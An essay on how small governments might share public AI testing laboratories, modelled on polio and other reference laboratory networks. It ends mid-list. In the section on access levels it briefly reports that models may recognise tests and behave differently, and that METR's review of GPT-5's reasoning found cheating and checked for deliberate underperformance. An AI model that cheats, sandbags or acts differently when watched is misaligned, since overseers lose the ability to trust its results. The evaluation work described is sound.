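# Shared public laboratories for testing AI: what small governments can learn from reference laboratory networks

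## What reference laboratories do, and why small governments might share AI testing

A reference laboratory confirms difficult results, sets testing methods and supports other laboratories. Hospitals, food inspectors and veterinary services depend on reference laboratories because few countries can maintain the equipment and specialists to test for every rare disease or contaminant. A local laboratory does the common tests and sends cases it cannot settle to a more capable laboratory, a step called referral. Governments have a similar problem with artificial intelligence, because they must decide which AI systems to buy, permit or restrict, and many have no team that can test them. A shared laboratory, a public AI testing body that serves several jurisdictions, would let them pool the work.

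Suppose a developer (the company or group that builds an AI model) offers a triage assistant to the health ministry of an island country of 300,000 people. Patients describe their symptoms in the national language, and the assistant tells them to call an ambulance, see a doctor that week or stay at home. The developer has good test results in English. The ministry's two employees who know machine learning spend most of their time on the hospital's records system. If the assistant misses heart attacks when patients describe them in the national language, people will die, and if it sends everyone to the emergency department, the country's only hospital will fill up.

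The minister needs an assessment, which is a judgement for a decision-maker that draws on evaluations and other evidence. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system does, with a scored or documented result. This ministry belongs to a small jurisdiction, meaning a country, territory or state whose government cannot afford its own full AI testing team.

### What an evaluation needs

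*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists the resources an evaluation needs: computing power, access to the model, test data, tools for running and scoring the tests, and the funding and agreements that keep all of this available. An evaluation also needs skilled people and time. Most of these resources cost about the same whether a country has 300,000 inhabitants or 80 million.

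To get access to a model, testers first have to negotiate with its developer over confidentiality and whether they can only send questions and read answers or can also inspect the model's internal workings. A small country needs as many lawyers for these negotiations as a large one.

The cost of computing power depends on the size of the model, the number of test questions and the number of repetitions, and it can be low. Among the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined, the Ugandan group Sunbird AI needed about 20 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips for one of its studies. A team in Barcelona used a single consumer-grade graphics card to test AI on fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. The hospitals could have afforded that card but, in Adan and colleagues' view, lacked the expertise, institutional capacity and authority to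 run the evaluation. Both studies were small and specialised, and long tests of the largest models cost far more.

Test material wears out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a single test question separates better AI models from worse ones:

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the ability of the best current models, and z, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which developers or their models have already seen the question or prepared for it. The function φ peaks where difficulty equals ability, so a question that every model answers correctly gives the tester almost no information. A question that has leaked into the training data is also almost uninformative. The validity B of the whole test is the weighted sum of d over all the questions, and the variance of the random noise in a score is proportional to 1/B². A test that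 loses half its validity therefore has four times the noise variance. Esposito and Zhang also assume that the cost of a new question rises faster than its difficulty, because few experts can write the hardest ones.

Their model concerns ranking the best systems against each other, but the ministry has a narrower problem. A case that nearly every system gets right still belongs in a triage test if a wrong answer would kill the patient. Leakage still affects the ministry, because once its test cases circulate online, the next version of the assistant may have learned them, and someone must write new ones.

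Qualified staff are harder to find than computers. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website from the months after the Seoul summit of May 2024, points out that public testing bodies compete for engineers with very rich companies. The British institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), opened an office in San Francisco to be near them. The island ministry might need a specialist in medical AI for only six weeks a year, and few such specialists will take that job. The need recurs because each substantial update of the assistant calls for another round of testing.

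If the general part of a triage test cost €1 million, a made-up figure, it would come to about €3.33 per inhabitant on the island and just over one cent in Germany. If F is the cost of this shareable part and L is the cost of the part each country must do for itself, n countries working alone spend n(F + L) in total. If they share, they spend F + nL + K, where K is the cost of coordination, so sharing saves (n − 1)F − K.

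The saving does not reduce L, which is large for the ministry. Local clinicians have to write or check cases in the national language, including how people there describe chest pain, and they have to know which clinics open on Sundays. The number of test cases needed does not depend on how many people speak the language, and only countries that use the same language can share the expense. Only the work after launch, such as following up complaints and accidents, grows with the number of patients.

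Some decisions need no laboratory. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice published by the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise. The advice is to establish which decision the work will inform and what result would change it, then to begin with light tests and go deeper only where those find something. On the island, two nurses testing the assistant with fifty invented patients might find within a week that it misunderstands common words for pain, and the ministry could then reject it without paying anyone.

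### Laboratories, proficiency tests and accreditation

Laboratory medicine divides the work of producing reliable results among several institutions, and people outside the field often confuse them.

When staff at a district hospital cannot identify the parasites in a blood sample, they send it to a reference laboratory, which examines the sample and reports what they are. The laboratory also writes down the method and trains the district's technicians, so that the district needs to send fewer samples the next year.

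A proficiency test checks whether laboratories get correct results. An organiser might send forty laboratories the same ten blood slides, four with malaria parasites and six without, and withhold the answers. Each laboratory reports what it sees, and the organiser scores each result against the assigned value, the answer that the test treats as correct. Reference laboratories take these tests too, because their microscopes can also be faulty.

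Accreditation is formal recognition by an outside body that a laboratory is competent to do specific tests. Inspectors check staff training, equipment maintenance, written procedures and records, and usually proficiency scores. The recognition covers only the tests listed on the certificate, so being accredited for malaria microscopy does not make a laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water.

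Each of these catches errors that the others miss. A good score on ten test slides shows little about the quality of a laboratory's routine work. An inspector may find every procedure in order and still not notice that a technician misreads one species of parasite. The island ministry's equivalents would be a team that retests the triage assistant, a check of that team against a system with known faults, and an outside body that vouches for the team's competence in testing medical AI.

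### When a ministry can believe an assessment

An assessment is credible when the tester is competent and free to report what it finds, and when the result applies to the place where the government will use it. Adan and colleagues similarly distinguish technical adequacy (the rigour and scale of a test) from contextual validity (its fit with the setting it is meant to inform), and treat independence as a separate matter.

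The developer's own engineers may be the most competent testers of the triage assistant, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Freedom to report also requires more than independence from the developer. Adan and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one that is also free of undue influence from whoever supplies the computers, money or access. For a shared laboratory, that would include its funders and its host state, meaning the government on whose territory or under whose authority it works.

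Local fit is the hardest condition for a distant laboratory to meet. The cheap method is to translate English test cases. AfroBench, a set of tests by the African research community Masakhane, covers 64 African languages, but many of its tasks are adapted from English material. As Adan and colleagues note, a low score may then reflect either a weak model or a test that no longer works after adaptation. Local groups can have the opposite problem. The African group Qhala criticised HealthBench, a set of medical tests for AI, and proposed an alternative, but did not control the infrastructure needed to put it into practice.

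A shared laboratory could therefore supply competence that the ministry lacks. Its freedom to report its findings depends on its statutes and funding. The ministry would have to provide most of the local cases and most of the people who can recognise a dangerous answer in the national language. If the ministry uses the laboratory's assessment but makes the decision itself, the arrangement is one of reliance.

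### Who tests AI for governments in late 2026

The closest thing to a laboratory network is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments announced the plan at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the Network began work that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation hosted a meeting of the members in San Diego in early December 2025, according to the US standards agency, NIST (2026). On 9 December, the UK government announced the Network's current name, its narrower focus on the science of measuring and evaluating AI, and the UK's role as coordinator.

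Since then the members have mostly written guidance. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists their points of agreement, including advice to consider different languages and cultures because safeguards may work differently from place to place. At a meeting in Seoul in mid-2026, they presented a first best-practice document for outside evaluators. They have also published three joint testing exercises, though Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of them. All this helps countries that already have testers. The Network's stated purpose is shared understanding and recognised methods, and does not include taking cases from non-member countries.

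Individual institutes have done more. Marta Granados Hernández, who held a Google policy fellowship, wrote in a 2026 opinion piece for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, that the British institute had evaluated more than 30 frontier models, the most capable of their time. The institute cannot impose decisions on governments or companies. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China, none of them small jurisdictions, have set up institutes since the Network's launch.

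The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, divides supervision between the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and national market surveillance authorities. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The national authorities supervise AI systems, which would include most products like the triage assistant, and may demand documentation, data sets and source code. By 2 August 2025, every member state had to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify products. Each state also had to name a single point of contact. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* explains that this contact deals with the AI Office and the authorities of the other states.

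Many states missed the deadline. The official register, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, listed eight of the 27 in April 2026, though national decisions were still pending in three of them (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had counted the same eight in March. The register lags behind events, however. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the law, counted nine states on 17 June 2026 that had named both authorities, twelve that had partly done so or had a proposal, and six that had named none. Four of the nine (Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta) were missing from the Commission's April list. Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reported that Germany followed on 29 July, when its implementing law took effect and the Federal Network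 Agency took up the task.

The six least populous member states show how uneven the picture was:

| Member state | European Commission register, April 2026 | Future of Life Institute count, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malta | No entry | Both authorities in place |
| Luxembourg | Data protection commission, decision pending | Draft law from December 2024 |
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | Both authorities in place, in one office |
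| Estonia | No entry | Neither authority in place |
| Latvia | Consumer Rights Protection Centre | Partly settled |
| Slovenia | Communications agency, decision pending | Both authorities in place |

A country's size did not determine its progress, since Malta and Cyprus had finished while Austria and Belgium had named nobody. Iceland, which is close in size to the imaginary island, is an observer on the AI Act's board, and in June the law did not yet apply there.

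A named authority may still have no one who can test a model. The Act requires adequate staff, money and infrastructure, and the EU plans to provide testing support for national authorities. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to conduct evaluations, request access to models and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but the responsible unit is small, with 36 people according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November several civil society groups complained in an open letter that the law's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

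Some smaller countries want more than this. Finland and Norway lead an initiative, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety, according to Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Both remain proposals, and a monitoring body would not necessarily test a product such as a triage assistant.

### Where the comparison with pathogens breaks down

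Viruses mutate, but a laboratory can keep an old strain in a freezer and compare next year's samples with it. It may not be able to keep an old version of the triage assistant, which probably runs on the developer's computers. The developer can replace the model behind it overnight for every patient on the island, so a careful test result from March may apply to a version that nobody has used since April.

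A laboratory doesn't need a manufacturer's consent to test a pathogen, though a government can refuse to ship samples abroad. AI developers usually decide who may examine their models and how closely, and Adan and colleagues cite research on evaluators who risk losing access or facing legal threats when they probe too hard. But if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, any laboratory with enough computing power can download a copy and keep it. A clinic can send a blood sample to a better laboratory, but if the ministry's assistant runs on a model without published weights, the ministry can send only its test questions and the answers it got. The laboratory will have to ask the developer for access to the assistant itself.

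## Which tests stay local and which are sent to a shared laboratory

A shared laboratory cannot run every test for every member, so a network needs a rule for which tests its members send. The Global Polio Laboratory Network, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and national governments set up around 1990, has one of the clearest rules. Roughly half of all countries have no polio laboratory, but the network has to test samples from paralysed children in those countries too.

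### A stool sample's route through the polio network

When a child suddenly loses the use of a limb, health workers collect stool samples, chill them and send them to a laboratory to check for polio, one of several possible causes. The polio laboratory in Melbourne asks senders to pack enough ice bricks to cover delays, follow airline rules for infectious substances and enclose a request form, according to VIDRL's *Specimen referral*. WHO wants at least 80% of samples to arrive within 72 hours of leaving the field. *Evaluation of AFP surveillance indicators in polio-free Ghana, 2009–2013* reports that Ghana beat that target in each of those years because couriers took samples straight from regional offices to the laboratory.

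Laboratory staff first have 14 days for virus isolation, in which they add the sample to living cells and watch whether a virus grows. If they find poliovirus, they have another seven days to tell whether it is wild virus, the weakened virus from the oral vaccine, or a vaccine virus that has mutated and may paralyse children again. They then send wild and suspicious viruses to a laboratory that can read their genetic sequence, which should report within seven days of receiving them. By comparing the sequence with earlier ones, scientists can work out where the virus came from, and health officials can decide where to vaccinate.

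These steps originally matched three tiers of laboratory. Diop, Kew and colleagues (2017), in *The Global Polio Laboratory Network as a Platform*, counted 146 laboratories:

| Tier | Number in 2017 | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| National and subnational | 123 | Isolate virus and refer it for typing |
| Regional reference | 17 | Serve several countries, tell wild from vaccine virus, and sequence viruses or pass them on |
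| Global specialized | 6 | Sequence viruses, make and distribute test chemicals and proficiency tests, do research |

About two years later, CSIS's *Polio Labs* gave the same total but counted 16 regional and seven global laboratories. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Global Polio Surveillance Action Plan 2025–2026* (2025) gives a total of 144 laboratories in 91 countries.

A laboratory's tier is now a weaker guide to what it can do. According to *Surveillance To Track Progress Toward Polio Eradication*, all 144 laboratories isolate virus, 134 can distinguish wild virus from vaccine virus, and 28 can sequence it. Many national laboratories therefore now do work they used to send to other laboratories.

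WHO links each country without a polio laboratory to a designated one elsewhere. *The African Polio Laboratory Network* (Tesfaye, Nomhwange and colleagues, 2026) maps 16 laboratories in 15 countries, which serve WHO's African region of 47 countries. African laboratories also test samples from Somalia and Djibouti, which belong to WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region. A country can use a different laboratory for each step of testing. The Central African Republic and Algeria, for example, isolate the virus at home but send it to France for sequencing.

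Staff refer a virus when a test gives a particular result, whether or not they find the case difficult. This limits the number of samples that need expensive sequencing. In 2025 the African laboratories received 77,230 stool samples from paralysed patients, while the laboratories that sequence for the region handled 1,726 poliovirus samples, about one for every 45 stool samples.

Until early 2025, only South Africa and Ghana could sequence polioviruses within the African network, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sequenced for some countries, including Nigeria. Then laboratories in Uganda and in Ibadan, Nigeria, began sequencing. Tesfaye and colleagues report much shorter delays for countries that had relied on distant laboratories, but give no before-and-after times. A nearby laboratory reduces travel time, but samples can still wait after they arrive. Ibadan, which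 sequenced the most samples (751), also took the longest, with a median of 11 days after arrival compared with four in Ghana and France. Across the region, 67% of results met the seven-day target, short of WHO's goal of 80%.

Under the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Guidance paper 10 Onboarding new GPLN Sequencing Laboratories* (2025), a laboratory must already have WHO accreditation for the two earlier steps before it can start sequencing, and its institution or government begins a ten-step process with a formal letter. The African network plans to add sequencing in 12 more laboratories, several of them with portable machines. Tests move from central to local laboratories as they become cheaper and local staff learn to run them, and a network for AI would need some similar way to transfer tests.

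### Three arrangements for small jurisdictions

The polio network serves both large and small countries. The Caribbean, the Pacific and the European Union have arrangements that particularly suit small jurisdictions, which differ mainly in who chooses the central laboratory.

Caribbean governments jointly own a regional laboratory through the Caribbean Public Health Agency (CARPHA), which they created by agreement in July 2011 and which started work in January 2013, according to Kaieteur News (2020). The agency has 26 member states, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). National laboratories do routine tests and send other samples to CARPHA's microbiology laboratory in Trinidad. The Trinidad Public Health Laboratory's *Client Handbook* (2026) has separate sections for samples that clients send to the laboratory and samples that the laboratory sends on to the regional one.

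A richer member can do more of its own testing and still use the centre to confirm unusual findings or compare methods. When the agency launched a reference laboratory for antibiotic resistance in July 2026, the Cayman Islands already tested which antibiotics worked against a patient's bacteria and had begun routine genetic surveillance, according to the Cayman Islands Government's *Statement from Chief Medical Officer* (2026).

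The centre also has to ration its work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency worked with the University of the West Indies to sequence the virus and asked countries for ten suitable samples a month, according to The Voice, a newspaper in Saint Lucia. Ten samples will probably include a common variant but miss a rare one. If a variant causes a share p of infections and the samples are random, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. This is 89% for a variant that causes 20% of infections and just under 10% for one that causes 1%. A small jurisdiction with a fixed allowance of AI tests would have the same difficulty detecting rare failures.

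Distances are larger in the Pacific, and the network there has a middle layer of laboratories. LabNet, the laboratory arm of the Pacific Public Health Surveillance Network, covers 22 countries and territories. National laboratories do basic tests. Four better-equipped ones, in Fiji, French Polynesia, Guam and New Caledonia, can help their neighbours, and reference laboratories in larger countries around the Pacific take the hardest cases. The middle layer means that some samples travel less far and that a country has more than one place to send them. Yet much of the specialist capacity belongs to governments outside the group of small jurisdictions, and those governments also have to serve their own patients.

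Papua New Guinea has far more people than most of its Pacific neighbours, but it too drew on foreign expertise when it confirmed a polio outbreak in June 2018. *Notes from the Field* (Bauri, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2019) has co-authors from laboratories in Melbourne, Tokyo and Manila, as well as from the national health department.

The EU lets each government choose between a reference laboratory at home and one abroad. Regulation 2017/625, which covers official checks on food, feed, and animal and plant health, requires every member state to name a national reference laboratory for each EU reference laboratory. There are dozens of EU reference laboratories, covering subjects from salmonella to pesticide residues, and a very small state could hardly equip a counterpart to each. Article 100 therefore allows a state to name a laboratory in another member state, or in Iceland, Liechtenstein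 or Norway, and several states may name the same one. The chosen laboratory helps the state's official testing laboratories with methods and training and checks how well they work.

Luxembourg relies on Belgium in this way, and did so before the regulation. A 2003 EU directive on foot-and-mouth disease listed one Belgian laboratory, now part of the public institute Sciensano, as serving both countries. Work with the live virus requires a sealed building, and Luxembourg has few cattle to justify the expense.

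For AI, the EU food rule would be the easiest of these to copy. The health ministry in the earlier example, on an island of 300,000 people, could name another country's institute as its reference laboratory for medical AI without waiting for 25 neighbours to agree on a treaty, and could switch to another later. But the institute would have to accept, and it would probably test its own government's systems first. Joint ownership, as in the Caribbean, gives small members a say over priorities, which a bilateral agreement may not.

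### Article 84 of the EU AI Act

The nearest counterpart in AI law is Article 84 of the EU's AI Act, which requires the European Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". These central facilities would help the national market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI products.

The article takes their tasks from Article 21(6) of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. That provision lists what EU testing facilities do for ordinary products such as toys and electrical goods:

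- test products when national market surveillance authorities, the EU's network of those authorities or the Commission ask
- give independent technical or scientific advice when the network asks
- develop new techniques and methods of analysis.

Article 84 widens the group that may ask for advice to include the Commission, any market surveillance authority and the AI Board, which consists of member states' representatives. Malta's authority could therefore take a technical question directly to the centre, without first persuading the other 26 member states that it matters.

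A health ministry could not send a request to the centre itself unless its government had made it a market surveillance authority. Otherwise, it would have to go through the authority, which may have other priorities. A country outside the EU has no right to make a request. The article does not set a deadline, a budget or the order in which the centre must take requests. It also has no equivalent of the polio network's rule on which results require a laboratory to refer a sample.

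The European Commission's draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, did not amend Article 84. The Commission's *Article 84* page still carried the original wording in June 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated a structure under the article. The page named none, but it mainly reproduces the law, so an announcement would be unlikely to appear there. Until a structure exists and has staff, a small member state's right to ask for tests has little practical value.

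### Sorting the health ministry's questions

The island's health ministry has five questions about the triage assistant. In the table, "regional" means a laboratory that several small jurisdictions share, and "specialist" means one of the few institutes in the world with a team for that type of test.

| The ministry's question | Where to test | What the ministry does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Is the assistant accurate in the national language? | Local | Writes the cases and judges the answers |
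| Can it reveal patients' data? | Regional | Lists where the data go and who can see them |
| Could someone misuse it in a cyberattack? | Specialist | Asks which model it runs on and who has tested that model |
| Does its advice fit national guidelines? | Local | Compares answers with its guidelines and services |
| Does it behave differently after an update? | Local, then regional if results worsen | Reruns saved cases and refers bad changes |

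Tests of accuracy in the national language have to stay local because the people who can recognise a wrong answer live in the country. A foreign laboratory can still advise on how many test cases to write and how to keep nurses from seeing the assistant's answer before they give their own.

Testing for leaks of patient data requires the same skills everywhere. Testers can put invented patients into a test copy of the system, then log in as another user and try to extract the patients' details. They need many attempts, because even if 300 independent attempts find no leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of attempts. A regional laboratory can automate thousands of attempts and reuse the software for the next country. The ministry still has to find out whether the developer keeps conversations and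 for how long, which it can do by reading the contract.

The risk that an AI system will be misused for cyberattacks depends on the underlying model, so one good test of a model serves every country that uses it. Testers need experienced hackers and isolated computer networks where the system can attack practice targets without harming anyone, and they should not share the details widely. The ministry may also decide that the result hardly affects its purchase, because keeping the triage assistant off the island will not stop criminals if they can get the same model elsewhere.

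Checks against national guidelines need to be done locally because an AI system's answer can be medically correct and still send a patient to a clinic that closed last year, or recommend a medicine that the island's pharmacies don't stock. A nurse with the current guidelines can find many such mistakes in an afternoon.

Updates need a rule like the polio network's, in which a defined result triggers referral. Suppose the ministry keeps 200 invented patients that it never publishes, 40 of them emergencies. Before an update, the assistant sent 38 of the 40 to hospital. Afterwards it sends 33, because it misses six it used to catch and catches one it used to miss. If the update had made no real difference, each of these seven changes would be equally likely to be for better or worse, and the chance of at least six being for the worse would be (7 + 1)/2⁷, or about 6%. This is above the usual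 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the ministry should still refer the problem, because an unnecessary retest does much less harm than a missed heart attack.

Like the form sent with a stool sample, the ministry's package should give the laboratory the background it needs: the exact questions, the assistant's answers, what the ministry's clinicians expected, the date, and the assistant's version and settings if the ministry knows them. The regional laboratory can then put the same cases to the assistant in other languages. If the assistant misses the emergencies in those languages too, the fault probably lies in its medical reasoning, and the laboratory can warn every other government that uses it.

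Some tests will later move from the regional laboratory to ministries. For example, if the laboratory packages its data-leak test so that a ministry employee can run it after a week's training, the ministry can take it over, just as most polio laboratories came to do their own virus typing.

### Slow transport, lost skills and dependence on the centre

Afghanistan sends polio samples to a regional reference laboratory in Islamabad. Closures of the land border with Pakistan disrupted those shipments from 12 October 2025, and a large backlog of untested samples built up, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*. On 11 January 2026, WHO (2026) counted nine Afghan cases of wild polio for 2025. By 15 March, WHO reported, the count for 2025 had reached 21. The newest addition was a patient who had fallen ill four months earlier, on 13 November,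 although the three laboratory steps should take no more than 28 days in total. Late testing of the backlog most likely explains the rise. Health officials planning vaccinations that winter had outdated information about where cases were occurring.

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative wants every high-priority country to be able to reach a sequencing laboratory with at most one international shipment by the end of 2026. It also wants at least 80% of the laboratories that serve these countries to have an approved contingency plan. One shipment is faster than two, but the Afghan samples had only one border to cross to reach Islamabad, so a contingency plan has to name another laboratory and another route.

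Text can be sent to a laboratory abroad in seconds, so delays in AI testing would come from legal review and queues at the laboratory rather than from shipping. Real conversations between patients and the assistant are medical records, and privacy law may forbid the ministry to send them abroad. Test cases about invented patients avoid this restriction, which is a good reason to write them before anything goes wrong.

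Local skill is harder to protect, because a team that refers all its difficult work gets little practice and after some years may not notice which cases are difficult. A laboratory that handles few samples can still be fast. In the African polio network, Zimbabwe's laboratory handled only 452 samples in 2025, compared with 18,929 in Ibadan, yet it had the shortest median time for virus isolation, at ten days. But speed is only part of competence, and these laboratories get regular training and outside checks that a two-person AI team in a ministry would lack.

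Caribbean health bodies try to build such skills. In July 2026, laboratory specialists from six small Eastern Caribbean countries and from Martinique attended four days of practical training in Barbados on molecular tests for measles, leptospirosis and hantavirus, according to PAHO's *Eastern Caribbean countries strengthen molecular diagnostic capacity* (2026). A shared AI laboratory could similarly have a ministry employee work on each case the ministry refers. The employee would learn how the testers reached their result and be better able to question the next one.

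In an emergency, countries can depend almost entirely on a shared laboratory. In March 2020, only CARPHA's laboratory could confirm a positive or negative COVID-19 result in Trinidad and Tobago, according to Searchlight's *CARPHA has only lab accredited to test for Covid-19 in the Caribbean* (2020). Many Pacific islands were sending samples to Australia or New Zealand just as airlines cancelled flights. Later that year, they received cartridges for testing machines that many of them already used for tuberculosis, which allowed them to test locally.

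Even laboratories that do their own tests may depend on a few suppliers. When Diop and colleagues described the polio network, none of its procedures came as a commercial kit, so WHO assigned the production of test chemicals to a few global laboratories. The network tests these chemicals under field conditions before it adopts a new procedure. Some African laboratories still ran low on critical supplies in 2025, and others with surplus stock shared it with them.

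### The faulty American COVID-19 test kit of 2020

CDC is one of the global polio laboratories, and around 2019 it was the largest, with 45 staff. American state laboratories expected to get their first test for the new coronavirus from CDC. In early 2020 CDC designed the test, made the kits and shipped them, but a fault in the kits left most state laboratories unable to test for weeks.

The kit tested for the virus using three sets of short synthetic DNA pieces, which CDC called N1, N2 and N3. If a set matched genetic material in a sample, the sample gave off a fluorescent signal. N1 and N2 targeted the new virus, and N3 targeted a wider group of related viruses as a further check. Before testing patients, each laboratory had to run the kit on a virus-free sample to check that it gave no signal.

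The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the test for emergency use on 4 February, and CDC began shipping kits within days. Almost at once, state laboratories checking the kits reported signals in samples that contained no virus. N3 caused most of the problems, and N1 also failed in some laboratories. A laboratory could use the kit on patients only if the kit passed this check. Only a handful of laboratories got it to pass, and the rest had to keep sending samples to CDC in Atlanta.

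Many state laboratories had scientists who could have built their own test. Before the emergency, laboratories commonly used their own tests without asking the FDA. Once the government declared an emergency, the FDA expected them to obtain authorisation first, and few could quickly assemble the evidence. On 24 February the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests. Two days later, laboratories got permission to run the CDC kit without N3. On 29 February the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to use their own tests once validated, while they were still preparing their applications.

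In June 2020 the general counsel's office of the US health department said the kits had probably failed because of contamination in CDC's own laboratories. An internal CDC review, which NPR reported that November, found that CDC had released the kits even though a late quality check suggested they could fail about a third of the time. In December 2021 CDC scientists reported that synthetic viral material had contaminated N1 and that a design flaw in N3 had let its components react with each other. In 2023 the health department's inspector general concluded that weak internal controls at CDC had led to the failure.

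An independent laboratory that ran a few finished CDC kits on virus-free samples would very likely have caught both the contaminated N1 component and the flawed N3 design, since state laboratories saw the false signals within days using the same simple check. This would have delayed shipping slightly but kept the country from losing confidence in its only kit. A second factory working from CDC's design would have helped less, because it could have supplied clean N1 but its N3 would have had the same flaw.

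In January, scientists at the Charité hospital in Berlin published a protocol for a test with a different design, and WHO distributed kits based on it to other countries. If the FDA had authorised a test of this kind alongside CDC's, state laboratories could have switched to it when CDC's kit failed.

With permission to test locally, the better-equipped laboratories could probably have started about two weeks sooner. They could have dropped N3 as soon as they traced the false signals to it, the fix the FDA accepted on 26 February. Smaller laboratories without the staff to validate a test would have gained less, and shortages of swabs and chemicals would still have held every laboratory back in March. Loose rules can also let inaccurate tests through, as happened after the FDA let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests with very little review in March 2020. It had to tighten the policy in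 May because many of the tests on the market were inaccurate.

A shared AI laboratory could repeat the CDC's mistake with a set of test questions. If it sent twenty ministries the same medical cases with a wrong answer marked as correct, all twenty would penalise good systems and might approve bad ones. Before sending the cases out, it should have another institute run them on a system whose faults are known. Its founding agreement should also let a ministry act on results from the ministry's own fifty cases, marked as provisional, when the central test fails or is late.

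## Getting access to the AI system that is to be tested

How much a laboratory can learn about the island's triage assistant depends on the access the developer provides. A tester who sees only what patients see can find dangerous answers but cannot tell whether the developer already knew about them.

### Five levels of access

The public interface is the app or website that patients use. Nurses can type in invented symptoms and save the replies, which show what a patient would have seen that day. A single dangerous reply proves that the assistant can give one. But typing is slow, and they can't see which model answered or what hidden instructions the developer had added to their question.

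A developer interface, often called an API, lets the laboratory's own software send questions to the model. The laboratory can run thousands of cases, repeat each one, control settings such as randomness, and often choose a named version of the model. It can then estimate how often the model misses a heart attack. That estimate may not hold for the finished product, though. If the company that sells the assistant has added a filter for chest pain, testers who connect directly to the underlying model won't see the filter's effect.

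Some tests require a version of the model without safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block others. When a protected model refuses to write attack software, the tester does not learn whether the model is able to write it. Criminals sometimes find ways around safeguards, so testers need to test the model with the safeguards off before they make claims about the worst it could do. Comparing the two versions also shows how much the model's safety depends on the safeguards.

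Access to internal workings covers the model's weights, its internal activity while it answers, and the text in which many models reason before they reply. Testers want this access partly because a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that this review exposed many cases of cheating and helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The answers alone would have been much weaker evidence. However, written reasoning can mislead, because it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

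The company's internal information includes training logs, earlier test results, incident reports and employees' explanations. For a 2025 review of Anthropic, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key staff. This kind of information supports claims about the company's conduct, such as whether it monitors all its internal uses of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise inside the company long before release, so a test of the final version would come too late.

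Records can also change a conclusion. After seeing private data and an unpublished version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The ministry already controls some useful evidence. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) distinguish what the developer knows about building a system from what its users know about how it works in practice. Often nobody collects what the users know. The island could start by recording each time a nurse overrules the assistant. The shared laboratory would then need only a developer interface to the complete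 product, including filters, to answer most of its questions.

### Models that anyone can download

If a developer has published a model's weights, a laboratory can reach the first four levels without asking the developer. It can run the model as often as it likes, remove many of the safeguards with a little extra training, and study the model's internal workings. The laboratory must still respect the licence, and it gets none of the developer's records. It would also need the instructions and filters that the triage company added to the model.

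A shared laboratory should archive every downloadable model that its members' products use, because those models may not be available later. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, reported that in July 2026 the US government was considering banning or limiting such models, and that most of the AI industry had signed an open letter against the idea. A government that restricted new downloads would have difficulty erasing copies already archived in other countries.

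### Does the tested version match the one in use?

The assistant that a laboratory tests can differ from the one patients use, even if both have the same name. The laboratory may have received an early version that the developer then trained further. The developer may also send some questions to another model. According to Masnick, Anthropic's Fable 5 switched users to an earlier model when it detected possible misuse. If a triage product worked this way, a patient asking about an overdose might get an answer from a model the laboratory had never tested.

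The software around a model also affects how well it performs. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said in October that good software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Even companies that run the same published model can get different results, for instance because they compress it to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them differed measurably from those of the original weights.

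To show that its result applies to the live assistant, the laboratory should record:

- the exact version name and, for downloadable weights, a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file does)
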